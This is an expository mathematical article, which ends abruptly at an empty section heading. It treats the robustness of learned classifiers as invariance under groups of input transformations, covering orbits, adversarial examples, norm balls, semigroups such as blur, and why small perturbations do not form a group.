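# Robustness of learned classifiers as invariance under groups of input transformations

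## Classifiers, perturbations and groups

In machine learning, a classifier is a function that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog" for photographs, or the digits 0 to 9 for handwritten numerals. A classifier is robust if its label stays the same when the input changes in ways that should not matter. For example, a photograph of a cat should keep the label "cat" if the cat is moved two pixels to the left or the image is made slightly grainier.

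Researchers state this requirement in two ways. Many pick a distance and ask for the same label on every input within that distance of the original. Others pick a family of transformations, such as shifts or rotations, and ask for the same label on an input and all its transformed versions. A function is invariant under a transformation if transforming the input leaves the output unchanged. Mathematicians usually consider families that are groups, which roughly means that one can combine any two transformations and undo any one. Whether the distance requirement is also a case of invariance depends on the definitions.

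### Learned classifiers

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. A grey-scale image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, so it is a vector x with 784 coordinates, each a brightness between 0 and 1. An n × n colour image has 3n² coordinates, because each pixel needs three values. A classifier that assigns one of k labels to images with m coordinates is a function f from ℝᵐ to {1, …, k}.

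To build a classifier f, an engineer chooses a general form with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and an algorithm sets them from examples whose labels are known. In a neural network, the general form is a chain of simple functions called layers. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein, 2025) describes a basic case, the multilayer perceptron. Each layer computes σ(Wx + b), where x is the layer's input, W is a matrix of weights, b is a vector, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. The last layer produces k scores, one per label, and the classifier picks the label with the highest score. The simplest classifier of this kind computes a single linear score, w·x + b = w₁x₁ + … + wₘxₘ + b, and assigns one label to inputs that score above zero and another to those below.

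Training lowers a loss, a number that is large when the network gives a low score to the correct label of a training example. The usual method, gradient descent, calculates how a slight change in each parameter would affect the loss, moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. The result is one function f from the enormous family that the chosen form allows. The basic procedure checks f only on the training examples, so its behavior on other inputs, even very close ones, has to be measured.

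### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, made that measurement for small changes to images. A tiny change does not turn one object into another, so one would expect a network that recognises objects well to keep its label. They tested this by taking an image x and a wrong label l, and searching for the change r with the smallest Euclidean length such that f(x + r) = l and every pixel stays between 0 and 1. The exact problem is hard, so they approximated it with a numerical optimiser that trades the size of r against the loss for the label l.

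Szegedy and colleagues' search succeeded on every image they tried, in all the networks they studied. They showed photographs that AlexNet, an image classifier of the time, had labelled correctly, next to altered copies that look the same to a person. AlexNet labelled every altered copy "ostrich". The researchers named these altered inputs adversarial examples. The average distortion over 64 such examples was about 0.0065, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

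Random noise causes far fewer errors than changes chosen to fool the network. On MNIST, altered images with an average distortion of 0.058 brought one small network to zero accuracy on its training set, while random noise of size 0.1 caused that network no errors. Noise that made the digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified. So the direction of the change matters far more than its size, and an attacker uses the network to find directions that cause errors. Szegedy and colleagues found that a sizable share of the altered images also caused errors in networks with other designs or other training data.

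*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses essentially the same definition, in which an adversarial example is a natural-looking input x̃, made by a well-crafted change to a real example x, on which the network gives a wrong output even though the distance ‖x − x̃‖ is very small.

### Groups and their actions, on four pixels

A group is a set G with an operation that combines any two elements of G into an element of G and satisfies three conditions. The operation is associative, so (ab)c = a(bc). The set contains an identity e, which leaves every element unchanged when combined with it. Every element a has an inverse a⁻¹ in G, which undoes it, so aa⁻¹ = a⁻¹a = e.

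Signals with four pixels, x = (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄), are enough to see how this works. Let s be the cyclic shift that moves every value one place to the right and brings the last value round to the front:

s·(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) = (x₄, x₁, x₂, x₃).

Applying s twice gives a shift by two places, s², and applying it three times gives s³. Applying it four times returns the signal to its original position, so s⁴ = e. The set {e, s, s², s³} is a group because any two shifts combine into another shift in the set, and each shift has an inverse in the set. For example, the inverse of s is s³, since one more shift after s³ gives e. The quarter turns of a square have the same structure. Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein use these turns as their running example and match them one to one with the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 under addition modulo 4.

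A group specifies only how its elements combine, so a separate definition, the group action, describes what they do to inputs. An action of G on a set X assigns to each g in G and x in X an element g·x of X, such that e·x = x and (gh)·x = g·(h·x). On four pixels, for instance, the second condition means that a shift by one place followed by a shift by two has the same effect as a shift by three. One group can act on many sets. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) explains that an action on positions automatically gives an action on signals, by the rule (g·x)(u) = x(g⁻¹u). The new value at position u is the old value at the position that g carries to u, so moving the four places also moves the pixel values in them.

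The orbit of x is the set of all inputs that the group can reach from it, {g·x : g in G}. The orbit of (1, 0, 0, 0) has four members:

(1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0, 1).

Some orbits are smaller. Shifting (1, 0, 1, 0) by two leaves it unchanged, so its orbit contains only that signal and (0, 1, 0, 1). The signal (1, 1, 1, 1) is the only one in its orbit.

A function f is invariant under G if f(g·x) = f(x) for every g in G and every x in X. The sum of the four pixels is invariant under cyclic shifts, but the value of the first pixel is not, since it is 1 on (1, 0, 0, 0) and 0 on its shift (0, 1, 0, 0).

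Equivariance is the companion notion for functions whose output ought to move along with the input. Here the condition is f(g·x) = g·f(x), where the group acts on the outputs as well. Let h add each pixel to its right-hand neighbour, with wrap-around:

h(x) = (x₁ + x₂, x₂ + x₃, x₃ + x₄, x₄ + x₁).

Then h(1, 0, 0, 0) = (1, 0, 0, 1). Shifting the input one place gives h(0, 1, 0, 0) = (1, 1, 0, 0), which is the earlier output shifted one place. This h is a small convolution, an operation that applies the same few weights at every position. *Geometric Deep Learning* describes the usual image network as a sequence of shift-equivariant convolutional layers followed by a shift-invariant pooling step that merges all positions into one value. A multilayer perceptron has neither property built in.

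### What a shift-invariant linear score can use

Suppose one wants the linear score w·x + b to be invariant under all four shifts. On the orbit of (1, 0, 0, 0) it takes the values w₁ + b, w₂ + b, w₃ + b and w₄ + b. Invariance requires these to agree, so all four weights equal some common number c, and the score becomes

c(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) + b.

Conversely, every score of this form is invariant, because a shift only reorders the terms of the sum. A shift-invariant linear score depends only on the sum of the pixels.

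A linear classifier gains little if it has to keep only its label, rather than its score, the same across shifts, and only on the data at hand. Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, proved that if a linear classifier separates two sets of signals together with all their cyclic shifts, then the sums of the signals' values are enough to separate them. Averaging the score w·x + b over all shifts of a signal x gives the mean weight times the sum of x, plus b, because each pixel value meets each weight equally often. If the score is negative on every shift of the signals in one set and positive on every shift of those in the other, the averages have the same signs, and they depend only on the sums. Singla and colleagues also derive from this fact a reduction in the margin, the gap between the two classes.

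The restriction comes from linearity and invariance together. The signals (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0) both sum to 2, so every shift-invariant linear score gives them the same value. The largest entry of the neighbour sum h differs between them. The first signal gives h = (2, 1, 0, 1), with maximum 2, and the second gives h = (1, 1, 1, 1), with maximum 1. This combined function is still invariant under every shift, because taking the maximum ignores position.

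### Orbits sort the inputs into classes

An equivalence relation is a relation ~ on a set that is reflexive (x ~ x), symmetric (if x ~ y then y ~ x) and transitive (if x ~ y and y ~ z then x ~ z). For example, "has the same birthday as" is an equivalence relation, but "is approximately equal to" is not transitive, because many small differences can add up to a large one.

Let x ~ y mean that some g in G carries x to y. This is an equivalence relation because G is a group. It is reflexive because the identity carries x to itself. It is symmetric because if g carries x to y, then g⁻¹ carries y to x. It is transitive because if g carries x to y and h carries y to z, then hg, which is also in G, carries x to z.

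Two orbits are therefore either identical or disjoint. If the orbits of x and y share an element z, then z = g·x = h·y for some group elements g and h. Then y = h⁻¹·z = (h⁻¹g)·x, so y lies in the orbit of x, and so does everything reachable from y. By the same argument, the orbit of y contains everything reachable from x, so the two orbits are identical. Since every input lies in its own orbit, the orbits partition the set of inputs, meaning that each input belongs to exactly one orbit.

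For four-pixel signals whose pixels are all 0 or 1, the partition is short enough to write out in full. The 16 signals fall into six orbits:

| Members of the orbit | Sum of the pixels |
|---|---|
| 0000 | 0 |
| 1000, 0100, 0010, 0001 | 1 |
| 1100, 0110, 0011, 1001 | 2 |
| 1010, 0101 | 2 |
| 1110, 0111, 1011, 1101 | 3 |
| 1111 | 4 |

### Norm balls and robust accuracy

Most research on adversarial examples uses distance to define which changes to an input are allowed. The perturbation set of an input x is the set of changed inputs that must keep the label of x. The standard choice is a norm ball, which contains all inputs x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε for some small ε. The norm measures the size of the change. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and the max norm is the largest change to any pixel.

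Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a reason for using the max norm. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel and discard anything finer, so a classifier should not respond to a change that is smaller than this precision in every pixel. They also showed how such small changes can still add up to a large change in a linear score w·x + b. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most ε raises the score most by moving every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. If the n weights have average magnitude m, the score rises by εmn. With m = 1 and ε = 0.1, the score rises by 0.4 for four pixels and by 78.4 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, though the max norm of the change is 0.1 in both cases.

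The same method works on neural networks if the gradient of the loss with respect to the input replaces the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.007, about the smallest change in pixel value that an 8-bit image can encode, to change the label that GoogLeNet, a large image network, gave to a photograph.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the classifier gives the true label, the one a careful human or the task itself would assign, on every member of the perturbation set. A norm ball has infinitely many members, so researchers often run an attack and count the inputs that are still classified correctly. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25, which they considered fair because each pixel amounts to "ink" or "no ink" and people read the altered digits without difficulty. A network with an error rate of around 1% on unaltered digits misclassified 89.4% of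 the altered ones, so its robust accuracy at that ε is at most 10.6%. Training on altered images as well reduced the error under this attack to 17.9%, which raises the upper bound to 82.1%. The true figure may be lower, since a better attack may find failures that this one missed. Ruling out such failures for a given input requires a certificate, a proof that the label is constant on the whole perturbation set.

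### The question for a trained network

For a four-pixel image, the ball and the orbit are different sets. The ball of radius 0.1 around (1, 0, 0, 0) contains (0.95, 0.05, 0, 0), which no shift produces, and excludes (0, 1, 0, 0), which is one shift away. Balls around nearby images also overlap without being equal, whereas two orbits that share a point are identical.

In the definition of invariance, the group acts on the inputs, so the classifier needs no group operation of its own. The condition f(g·x) = f(x) compares two outputs of f and is meaningful for any function on those inputs. It therefore applies to a trained network, whose parameters are numbers found by gradient descent, and the network may or may not satisfy it.

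Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, distinguish the task from the model. The task is an unknown function y with a known symmetry, and the model f is a learned approximation to y that need not share the symmetry. The task's symmetry group depends on its subject matter. *Geometric Deep Learning* gives the example of tissue samples, which can land under the microscope either way up, so a mirrored image should get the same label, whereas mirroring a road sign can change its meaning.

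The requirement that the label f assigns should not change comes from the task, and people apply it to shifts, mirror images, sensor noise and adversarial perturbations. When f is a trained network, for which of these is the requirement equivalent to invariance under a group?

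## Robustness as the same label on every orbit

In the strictest sense, a classifier f on a set X of inputs is robust to the transformations in a group G if it is invariant under G:

f(g·x) = f(x) for every g in G and every x in X.

Equivalently, f assigns a single label to each orbit. Different orbits may share a label. For example, the 16 binary four-pixel signals form six orbits under shifts, so 2⁶ = 64 of the 2¹⁶ = 65,536 two-label classifiers are shift-invariant.

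### A condition on outputs only

The condition compares only outputs of f, so if two networks compute the same function, either both are invariant or neither is, even if their parameters differ. For example, swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, reorders the parameters without changing the function.

The weights of an invariant classifier need not look symmetric either. Take the linear score

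x₁ + 1.1x₂ + 0.9x₃ + x₄ − 0.5

and assign the label "on" if it is positive and "off" if it is negative. The signal 0000 scores −0.5. Every other signal of 0s and 1s scores at least 0.4. On these 16 signals the label is "on" exactly when some pixel is 1, and no shift changes that, although the four weights are unequal. The score itself does change under shifts, from 0.6 on 0100 to 0.4 on 0010, but the label does not.

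### All inputs, the data, or up to a tolerance

The same classifier is no longer robust to shifts once pixels can take values between 0 and 1. The signal (0, 0.5, 0, 0) scores 0.05, and its shift (0, 0, 0.5, 0) scores −0.05, so they get different labels.

Shao, Montasser and Blum (2022), in *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances*, require f(g·x) = f(x) for every g in G, but only for x in a chosen set. The natural choice is the support of the data distribution, roughly the set of inputs that can occur. Even with that choice, this requirement covers some inputs that never occur. For example, if all photographs in the data are upright and G contains the half turn, the label also has to be right on upside-down cars.

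A weaker version compares two inputs in the same orbit only if both occur in the data. Shao and colleagues illustrate the difference with four inputs, 1, −1, 2 and −2, and the group that flips the sign. The data contain only 1 and 2, both with true label 0. A classifier that always outputs 0 is invariant on the orbits {1, −1} and {2, −2}. A classifier that outputs 1 on negative numbers and 0 on positive ones also makes no error on the data, but it gives different labels to the two inputs in each orbit. It passes the weaker test because −1 and −2 never occur in the data.

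Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, use a version of the weaker test for rotations and shifts of photographs. They consider it too demanding to require a constant output on whole orbits, because large transformations, such as turning a tower upside down, rarely occur in nature, and a large enough one can mislead people too. They require it only on the part of each orbit that lies in the support. These parts still sort the inputs that occur into separate classes, because two orbits are either identical or disjoint.

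Schuchardt and colleagues relax the equality itself, allowing the output to change by at most δ under some measure of distance between outputs. For labels, the usual distance is 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree, and δ = 0 gives the exact condition. For scores, a positive δ is useful. The example score above equals the sum of the pixels plus 0.1(x₂ − x₃) − 0.5, so shifting a signal with pixels between 0 and 1 changes the score by at most 0.2. Any such signal whose score is more than 0.2 from zero therefore keeps its label under all shifts. Yang and colleagues use the same idea in training, where exact invariance usually can't be achieved, by penalising the network for differences between its outputs on an image and on transformed copies of it.

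### What each version takes to check

If the group is finite, evaluating f once per group element shows whether f assigns the same label to every point in an input's orbit. This takes four evaluations for quarter turns, 784 for the cyclic shifts of a 28 × 28 MNIST digit, and 10! = 3,628,800 for the reorderings of a list of ten points. A continuous group, such as all rotations of the plane, has infinitely many elements, so evaluations can only sample the orbit, and guaranteeing the same label on all of it requires a certificate.

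Checking inputs one at a time cannot in practice show that the condition holds for all of them, because there are 256⁷⁸⁴, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸, 8-bit images of MNIST's size. One failure refutes the condition, but confirming it requires a proof that uses the form of f. Such a proof is possible, for example, when f depends only on the sum of the pixels.

The group structure can shorten such a proof. If f(s·x) = f(x) for every x, where s is the shift by one place, then

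f(s²·x) = f(s·(s·x)) = f(s·x) = f(x),

and the same step works for s³ and so on. It is enough to prove the condition for s. The shortcut uses the condition at s·x as well as at x, so it does not work from a check at one input. It also weakens when there is a tolerance. If a shift by one place changes the score by at most δ, then on a ring of 28 pixels two members of an orbit can be 14 shifts apart, and their scores can differ by up to 14δ.

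One can use a random sample of the data to estimate how often the condition fails. If none of 10,000 independent test inputs shows a failure on its orbit, the failure rate is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. The estimate applies only to inputs from the same distribution, and an attacker can choose inputs from outside it.

### Every partition comes from a group

The orbits of a group partition the set of inputs X. Conversely, for any partition of X into classes, there is a group whose orbits are exactly those classes.

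To prove this, let G be the set of all bijections of X that map each class onto itself. A bijection is a map that sends different inputs to different inputs and reaches every input, so it has an inverse. The bijections in G may rearrange the inputs within a class but never move an input to another class. G contains the identity, the inverse of each of its members, and the composition of any two of them. Composition of maps is associative, so G is a group.

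The orbits of G are the classes. No member of G moves an input out of its class, so each orbit lies inside one class. If x and y are in the same class, the map that swaps x and y and leaves all other inputs unchanged belongs to G, so y is in the orbit of x.

This group can be much larger than necessary. The six shift orbits of the 16 binary signals have 1, 4, 4, 2, 4 and 1 members, so 1! · 4! · 4! · 2! · 4! · 1! = 27,648 bijections map each orbit to itself. The four cyclic shifts have the same orbits. Since invariance depends only on a group's orbits, a classifier is invariant under the large group exactly when it is invariant under the shifts.

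### When a requirement is a group invariance

Any "same label" requirement can be written as a set of pairs of inputs (x, y) that must share a label. *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (Chandrasekaran, Tang and colleagues, 2019) defines invariances this way, as relations on pairs of inputs. One of its examples relates two images of road signs if the signs have the same shape. Another relates two inputs if they are at most ε apart.

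The list of pairs is the orbit relation of some group exactly when it is an equivalence relation. Orbit relations are always reflexive, symmetric and transitive. Conversely, an equivalence relation sorts the inputs into classes, and the bijections that map each class to itself form a group whose orbits are those classes. "Has the same shape as" is an equivalence relation because it holds when one function, the shape, has the same value at both inputs. (Several road signs share a shape, so Chandrasekaran and colleagues use shape to narrow the label down to a set of signs, and another classifier picks one of them.) "Is within ε of", the relation that norm balls define, is not transitive, so it is not the orbit relation of any group.

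If a classifier must give x and y the same label, and y and z the same label, then it must also give x and z the same label, even if that pair is not on the list. Imposing the listed requirements at every input therefore amounts to requiring invariance under an equivalence relation that may include pairs not on the list. This larger relation may not suit the task.

### Why the group has to come first

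The partition argument also shows that every classifier is invariant under some group. For any classifier f, the bijections that map each decision region (the set of inputs given a particular label) to itself form a group, and f is invariant under it by construction. Szegedy and colleagues altered photographs of other things so that AlexNet labelled them "ostrich". AlexNet's group contains a map that swaps one of these photographs with a photograph of a real ostrich, since AlexNet gives both the same label. Even a classifier that assigns each input a fixed label by coin toss has such a group.

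So every f is invariant under some group, and we can't judge its quality from that fact alone. Invariance is informative only if we choose the group without looking at f. We then check whether every transformation in the group maps each decision region of f to itself. Shao and colleagues work in this order, first assuming that the true labels are constant on the orbits of the inputs that occur and then asking how well a learner does.

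Defining the group by the true labels of all inputs makes the invariance requirement too strong, because it then contains the whole classification task. Let G be the group of all bijections on the inputs that preserve the true label. A classifier that is invariant under G gives one label to all true cats, one to all true dogs, and so on. If it is also right on one example of each class, it is right on every input. Nobody can list the members of G without already knowing the true label of every image. Cyclic shifts avoid this problem because one can compute s·x by moving pixels, without knowing what x shows.

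### Testing the axioms on real transformations

Many families of changes that people want a classifier to ignore are not groups. The table checks each family against the group axioms. "Inverses" means that for each change in the family, some member of the family undoes it on every input.

| Family of transformations | Closed | Identity | Inverses | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic shifts of an image | yes | yes | yes | group |
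| Quarter turns of a square image | yes | yes | yes | group of 4 elements |
| Reorderings of a list of N points | yes | yes | yes | group of N! elements |
| Rotations by any angle, rounded to the pixel grid | no | yes | no | neither |
| Cropping, with black outside a rectangular window | yes | yes | no | semigroup |
| Gaussian blur | yes | only as a limit | no | semigroup |
| Brightening, with values above 1 clipped to 1 | yes | yes | no | semigroup |
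| Brightening and darkening, with clipping at 0 and 1 | no | yes | no | neither |
| Compression at several quality settings | no | no | no | neither |
| Paraphrase with exactly the same meaning | yes | yes | yes, as a relation | equivalence relation without a usable group |

The transformations in the table's three groups only move values to new positions. A cyclic shift permutes the pixels, a quarter turn maps the square grid onto itself, and a reordering changes only the order in which a file lists the points of a shape. No value is lost, so each transformation can be undone.

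Non-cyclic shifts lack this property. In many experiments, including those of Yang and colleagues, pixels that leave the frame are lost and black pixels fill the gap. Shifting (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8) one place to the right then gives (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6), and shifting back gives (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0), so the last value is not recovered. The combined operation keeps three pixels in place and blackens the fourth, which no shift does, so these shifts lack closure as well as inverses.

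### Rotations on a pixel grid

Rotations of the continuous plane about a point form a group. But a digital image has values only at grid points, and a 45° rotation moves every grid point except the centre off the grid. The simplest remedy is to send each pixel to the grid point nearest its rotated position.

A 45° rotation about (0, 0) takes the pixel at (1, 0) to about (0.71, 0.71) and the pixel at (2, 0) to about (1.41, 1.41). Both round to (1, 1), so the rounded rotation has no inverse.

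Closure also fails. Two 45° turns should make a quarter turn, which takes (2, 0) to (0, 2), but two rounded turns take it to (1, 1) and then to (0, 1). No single rounded rotation takes (2, 0) to (0, 1), because rotation keeps the point at distance 2 from the centre and rounding then moves it by at most 0.71, while (0, 1) is at distance 1. After eight rounded 45° turns, a full circle, the pixel that started at (2, 0) ends at (1, 0).

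Guihéneuf (2015), in *Discretizations of isometries*, calculated how much information this method loses. For an angle θ between 0° and 90°, the mean share of grid points that receive a pixel is

1 − (cos θ + sin θ − 1)².

The share of grid points that are filled is 1 for rotations of 0° and 90° and about 0.83 for 45°. Guihéneuf proved that this share falls towards zero as the number of rotations grows, for a generic sequence of rotations (most sequences, in a precise topological sense).

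Some angles may avoid these collisions. *Rotation on the digital plane* (Hannusch and Pethő, 2021) proves that when coordinates are rounded down, every angle other than a multiple of 90° makes some pixels collide and leaves some grid points empty. It indicates that the same holds for rounding to the nearest grid point. However, Guihéneuf reports a result of Bertrand Nouvel that characterises a countably infinite set of angles at which rotation with rounding to the nearest point is one-to-one. The two accounts conflict on rounding to the nearest point, but under either one a typical angle loses pixels.

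At most two pixels ever land on the same grid point, so *Incremental and Transitive Discrete Rotations* handles collisions by storing the extra pixel in a second layer of the image. Ordinary image software instead interpolates, computing each new pixel as a weighted average of nearby old ones. This avoids holes but blurs the image a little more with each rotation.

Yang and colleagues state their theory for ideal images, which have a colour at every point of the plane and can be rotated without rounding. They assume that each pixel image comes from exactly one ideal image, so that they can rotate the ideal image and sample it again. They note that this assumption does not hold in general for real pixels, and they use interpolation in their experiments. Exact invariance under all rotations therefore applies to the mathematical model of the image, and a network that reads pixels can have it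 only approximately. Aliasing, the distortion from sampling a signal too coarsely, causes further departures from exact invariance inside a network.

### One-way transformations and semigroups

Worrall and Welling (2019), in *Deep Scale-spaces*, point out that many changes in real data are irreversible. Their examples include occlusion, shrinking a digital image and normalising the lighting of pixels. Each deletes information, so nothing can recover the original from the result alone.

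Such changes fit the structure of a semigroup, which is a set closed under an associative operation. A semigroup need not contain an identity or inverses. The standard example is Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel by an average weighted towards its nearest neighbours. In Worrall and Welling's notation, a blur by an amount s followed by a blur by t equals a blur by s + t. The amounts are positive, so no blur undoes another. *Scale Equivariant Neural Networks with Morphological Scale-Spaces* (2021) adds examples such as erosion and dilation, which replace each pixel by the darkest or the brightest value near it.

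Much of the theory holds without inverses. A semigroup acts on inputs by the same rule as a group, (st)·x = s·(t·x), and the equations for invariance and equivariance keep their form. *Scale Equivariant U-Net* (2022) uses such an action to build a network whose output shrinks along with its input. It covers only shrinking, because enlarging a digital image would require inventing detail. With a group, moving a filter over an image gives the same results as moving the image the opposite way under the filter. Without inverses, Worrall and Welling cannot use this equivalence, so their layers transform the image itself.

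When a transformation such as blurring can't be undone, the sets of images reachable from each starting image no longer partition the input space. Blurring turns a sharp photograph into its blurred copy, but no allowed transformation turns the copy back into the original. The set reachable from the sharp photograph therefore strictly contains the set reachable from the blurred copy, whereas two orbits of a group are either identical or disjoint.

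If a semigroup can bring two inputs to the same result, a classifier invariant under it must give them the same label. For example, let b replace each pixel of a four-pixel signal with the average of itself and its right-hand neighbour, with wrap-around. Then b sends both (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1) to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). If f(b(x)) = f(x) for every x, f must give both striped signals the same label as the grey one, and therefore the same label as each other, even though applying b repeatedly never turns one striped signal into the other.

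Brightening is a severe example. The transformations that add c ≥ 0 to every pixel and clip at 1 are closed under composition, since adding 0.2 and then 0.3 has the same effect as adding 0.5. But adding 1 turns every image white, so a classifier that is invariant under all brightenings must be constant, giving every image the label of the white image. Cropping has the same problem if the window may shrink to nothing. Without clipping, adding c is reversible and the transformations for all real c form a group, so the problem comes entirely from the limited range of pixel values. If darkening is also allowed, the set with clipping is no longer closed. Adding 0.3 and then subtracting 0.3 sends both 0.9 and 0.7 to 0.7 but leaves 0.5 unchanged, and no single addition with clipping does that.

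A transformation without an inverse can still give a reasonable equivalence relation. Image compression such as JPEG rounds numbers that describe the image, so many images compress to the same file. A simplified version rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.1, which sends both 0.38 and 0.42 to 0.4. Rounding a second time changes nothing. If rounding must not change the label, then two images are required to share a label exactly when they round to the same image. This is an equivalence relation, so by the partition argument its classes are the orbits of some group, although the rounding map does not belong to that group.

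Rounding with one step size and then another can give a different result from rounding once with the second. Rounding 0.49 to the nearest multiple of 0.2 gives 0.4, and rounding that to the nearest multiple of 0.3 gives 0.3, but rounding 0.49 directly to the nearest multiple of 0.3 gives 0.6. Compressing at one quality setting and then at another therefore generally differs from compressing once, so the family is not closed under composition.

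### Paraphrase

People expect a text classifier, such as a spam filter, to keep its label when someone rewords a message. If paraphrases must mean exactly the same thing, paraphrase is an equivalence relation, so the sets of synonymous texts are the orbits of some group. But the partition argument builds this group from those sets, so we can't write down its members without first knowing which texts mean the same. A program that could determine this for all texts would already solve most of the problem.

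The groups we can compute cover only a small part of paraphrase. Swapping "big" and "large" wherever they occur is its own inverse, so together with the identity it forms a group of two elements. This group links "a big dog" to "a large dog", but not to "a dog of considerable size". It also links "my big sister" to "my large sister", which means something else. Grammatical rules also have limited coverage, since a rule that turns active sentences into passive ones must leave unchanged every sentence that has no passive form.

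In practice, most paraphrases preserve meaning only roughly, so paraphrase is not even a transitive relation. Each rewording in a long chain may be acceptable even though the last text means something very different from the first.

### A valid group can be the wrong one

The axioms require only that transformations combine and reverse properly. They do not involve the true labels, so a family of transformations can satisfy all of them and still be wrong for a task.

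The identity and the half turn form a group of two elements on square images. A half turn makes a handwritten 6 look like a 9. A classifier that is invariant under this group gives both images the same label, so it gets at least one wrong. Suppose each digit makes up a tenth of the test set and the turned 6s are indistinguishable from the 9s. Then no invariant classifier gets more than 90% of the test set right. Schuchardt and colleagues similarly note that a distance that ignores rotation can suit the task of outlining cell nuclei in images but fails to separate a handwritten 6 from a 9.

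Restricting the condition to inputs that occur in the data does not help with the digits, because a 6 rotated by a half turn occurs there as a 9. The limit on rotations has to come from what people recognise. Yang and colleagues suggest experiments to find the range of angles over which people take about the same time to label an image correctly. A 10° turn leaves a 6 readable as a 6, but eighteen such turns make a half turn, which makes it look like a 9, so the permitted rotations do not form a group.

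## Small perturbations do not form a group

Most work on adversarial examples asks for the same label only near each data point. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, state the usual definition. Let B(x, ε) be the norm ball of radius ε around x. A classifier f is robust at x with radius ε if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in B(x, ε).

If the shared label is also the true label y, they call f astute at (x, y). The robust accuracy of f is the fraction of the data at which f is astute.

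### The worst-case loss

Ordinary training lowers the average loss E ℓ(f(X), Y), where X is a random input from the data, Y is its label, and f(X) here means the network's scores. Adversarial training lowers the worst-case loss

E max ℓ(f(x′), Y), with the maximum over all x′ in B(X, ε).

For each training example, an attack searches the ball for an input with a high loss. Gradient descent then changes the network's parameters to lower the loss at that input, and the two steps repeat. The search is approximate, so the true worst-case loss can be higher than the loss at the input it finds.

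The worst-case loss is low only if the predicted label is both constant on the ball and correct. Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2020) separate these two properties in *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness*. By their definition, a classifier that gives every input the same label is maximally robust, though its robust accuracy on ten equally frequent digits is 10%.

They also prove a link between the two. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of the data, and a random perturbation changes the true label in 1% of cases and the classifier's label in 3%. Then the classifier is right on at least 95 − 1 − 3 = 91% of the perturbed data.

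### The closure lemma

Suppose we require local robustness at every input, as the definition of invariance does. Let S be any set of maps from the input space X to itself. If f(t·x) = f(x) for every t in S and every x in X, then f is also unchanged by every composition of maps in S.

The proof is the same as for repeated cyclic shifts. Let x₀ = x and xₖ = tₖ·xₖ₋₁ for k = 1, …, n, where t₁, t₂, …, tₙ are maps in S. The assumption at xₖ₋₁ gives f(xₖ) = f(xₖ₋₁) for each k, so f(xₙ) = f(x₀).

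The classifier f is also invariant under the inverse of any invertible t in S, because applying the assumption to the input t⁻¹·x gives f(x) = f(t·(t⁻¹·x)) = f(t⁻¹·x). So if every map in S has an inverse, f is invariant under the group that S generates, which is the smallest group containing S.

S need not be a group. The additions x → x + r with ‖r‖ ≤ ε include the identity and the inverse of each member, but they are not closed under composition. If ε = 0.1, for example, two changes of size 0.1 can add up to a change of size 0.2. The lemma still extends the invariance requirement to these larger changes. On the space of all vectors, the small additions generate the group of all additions, which has a single orbit containing every input.

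### Ten small steps, or six rotations

Let the inputs be the numbers from 0 to 1, and require the same label for any two inputs at most 0.1 apart. Then

f(0) = f(0.1) = f(0.2) = … = f(1),

which takes ten steps. Every other number in the interval is within 0.1 of one of these eleven, so f is constant. (The argument compares pairs of inputs inside the interval, so it doesn't matter that adding 0.1 to 0.95 would leave it.)

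The same is true of images. A photograph of a cat can be faded into one of a dog in ten equal steps. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so no pixel changes by more than 0.1 in a step, however many pixels there are. With ε = 8/255, a common choice for colour photographs, the fade takes 32 steps. A smaller ε requires more steps, but the fade is still possible, so only constant classifiers are robust at every image.

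Suppose that rotating any image by up to 30° never changes a classifier's label, even if the image has already been rotated. Six 30° rotations make a half turn, so the classifier gives a handwritten 6 the same label as a 9. A limit of 1° has the same consequence after 180 rotations.

A classifier that gets both the 6 and the 9 right must change its label somewhere along this chain. The sensible place to change it is among digits lying on their sides, because these rarely occur.

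### Tying the requirement to data points

Local robustness therefore has to be defined at the data points. On the interval, let the data be 0.2 with label A and 0.8 with label B, and let ε = 0.1. A classifier that switches from A to B at 0.5 is robust at both data points. It isn't robust at 0.45, but no data point lies there. The chain argument from 0.2 to 0.8 fails because its second step needs robustness at 0.3, where the definition doesn't require it.

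Chains can still run through the data points. If two data points are at most 2ε apart, their midpoint lies in both balls, so a classifier that is robust at both points must give them the same label. With ε = 0.1, data at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 force one label on the whole interval, just as before. The distances between classes therefore determine whether an accurate classifier can meet the local requirement.

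An average robustness score also depends on the choice of points. Tibo and colleagues describe one score that averages the distance to the decision boundary over the whole input space, so it depends only on the shape of the decision regions. They also describe a score that weights each input by how likely it is to occur, so it is unaffected by how close the boundary is to images that never occur.

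### Classes more than 2ε apart

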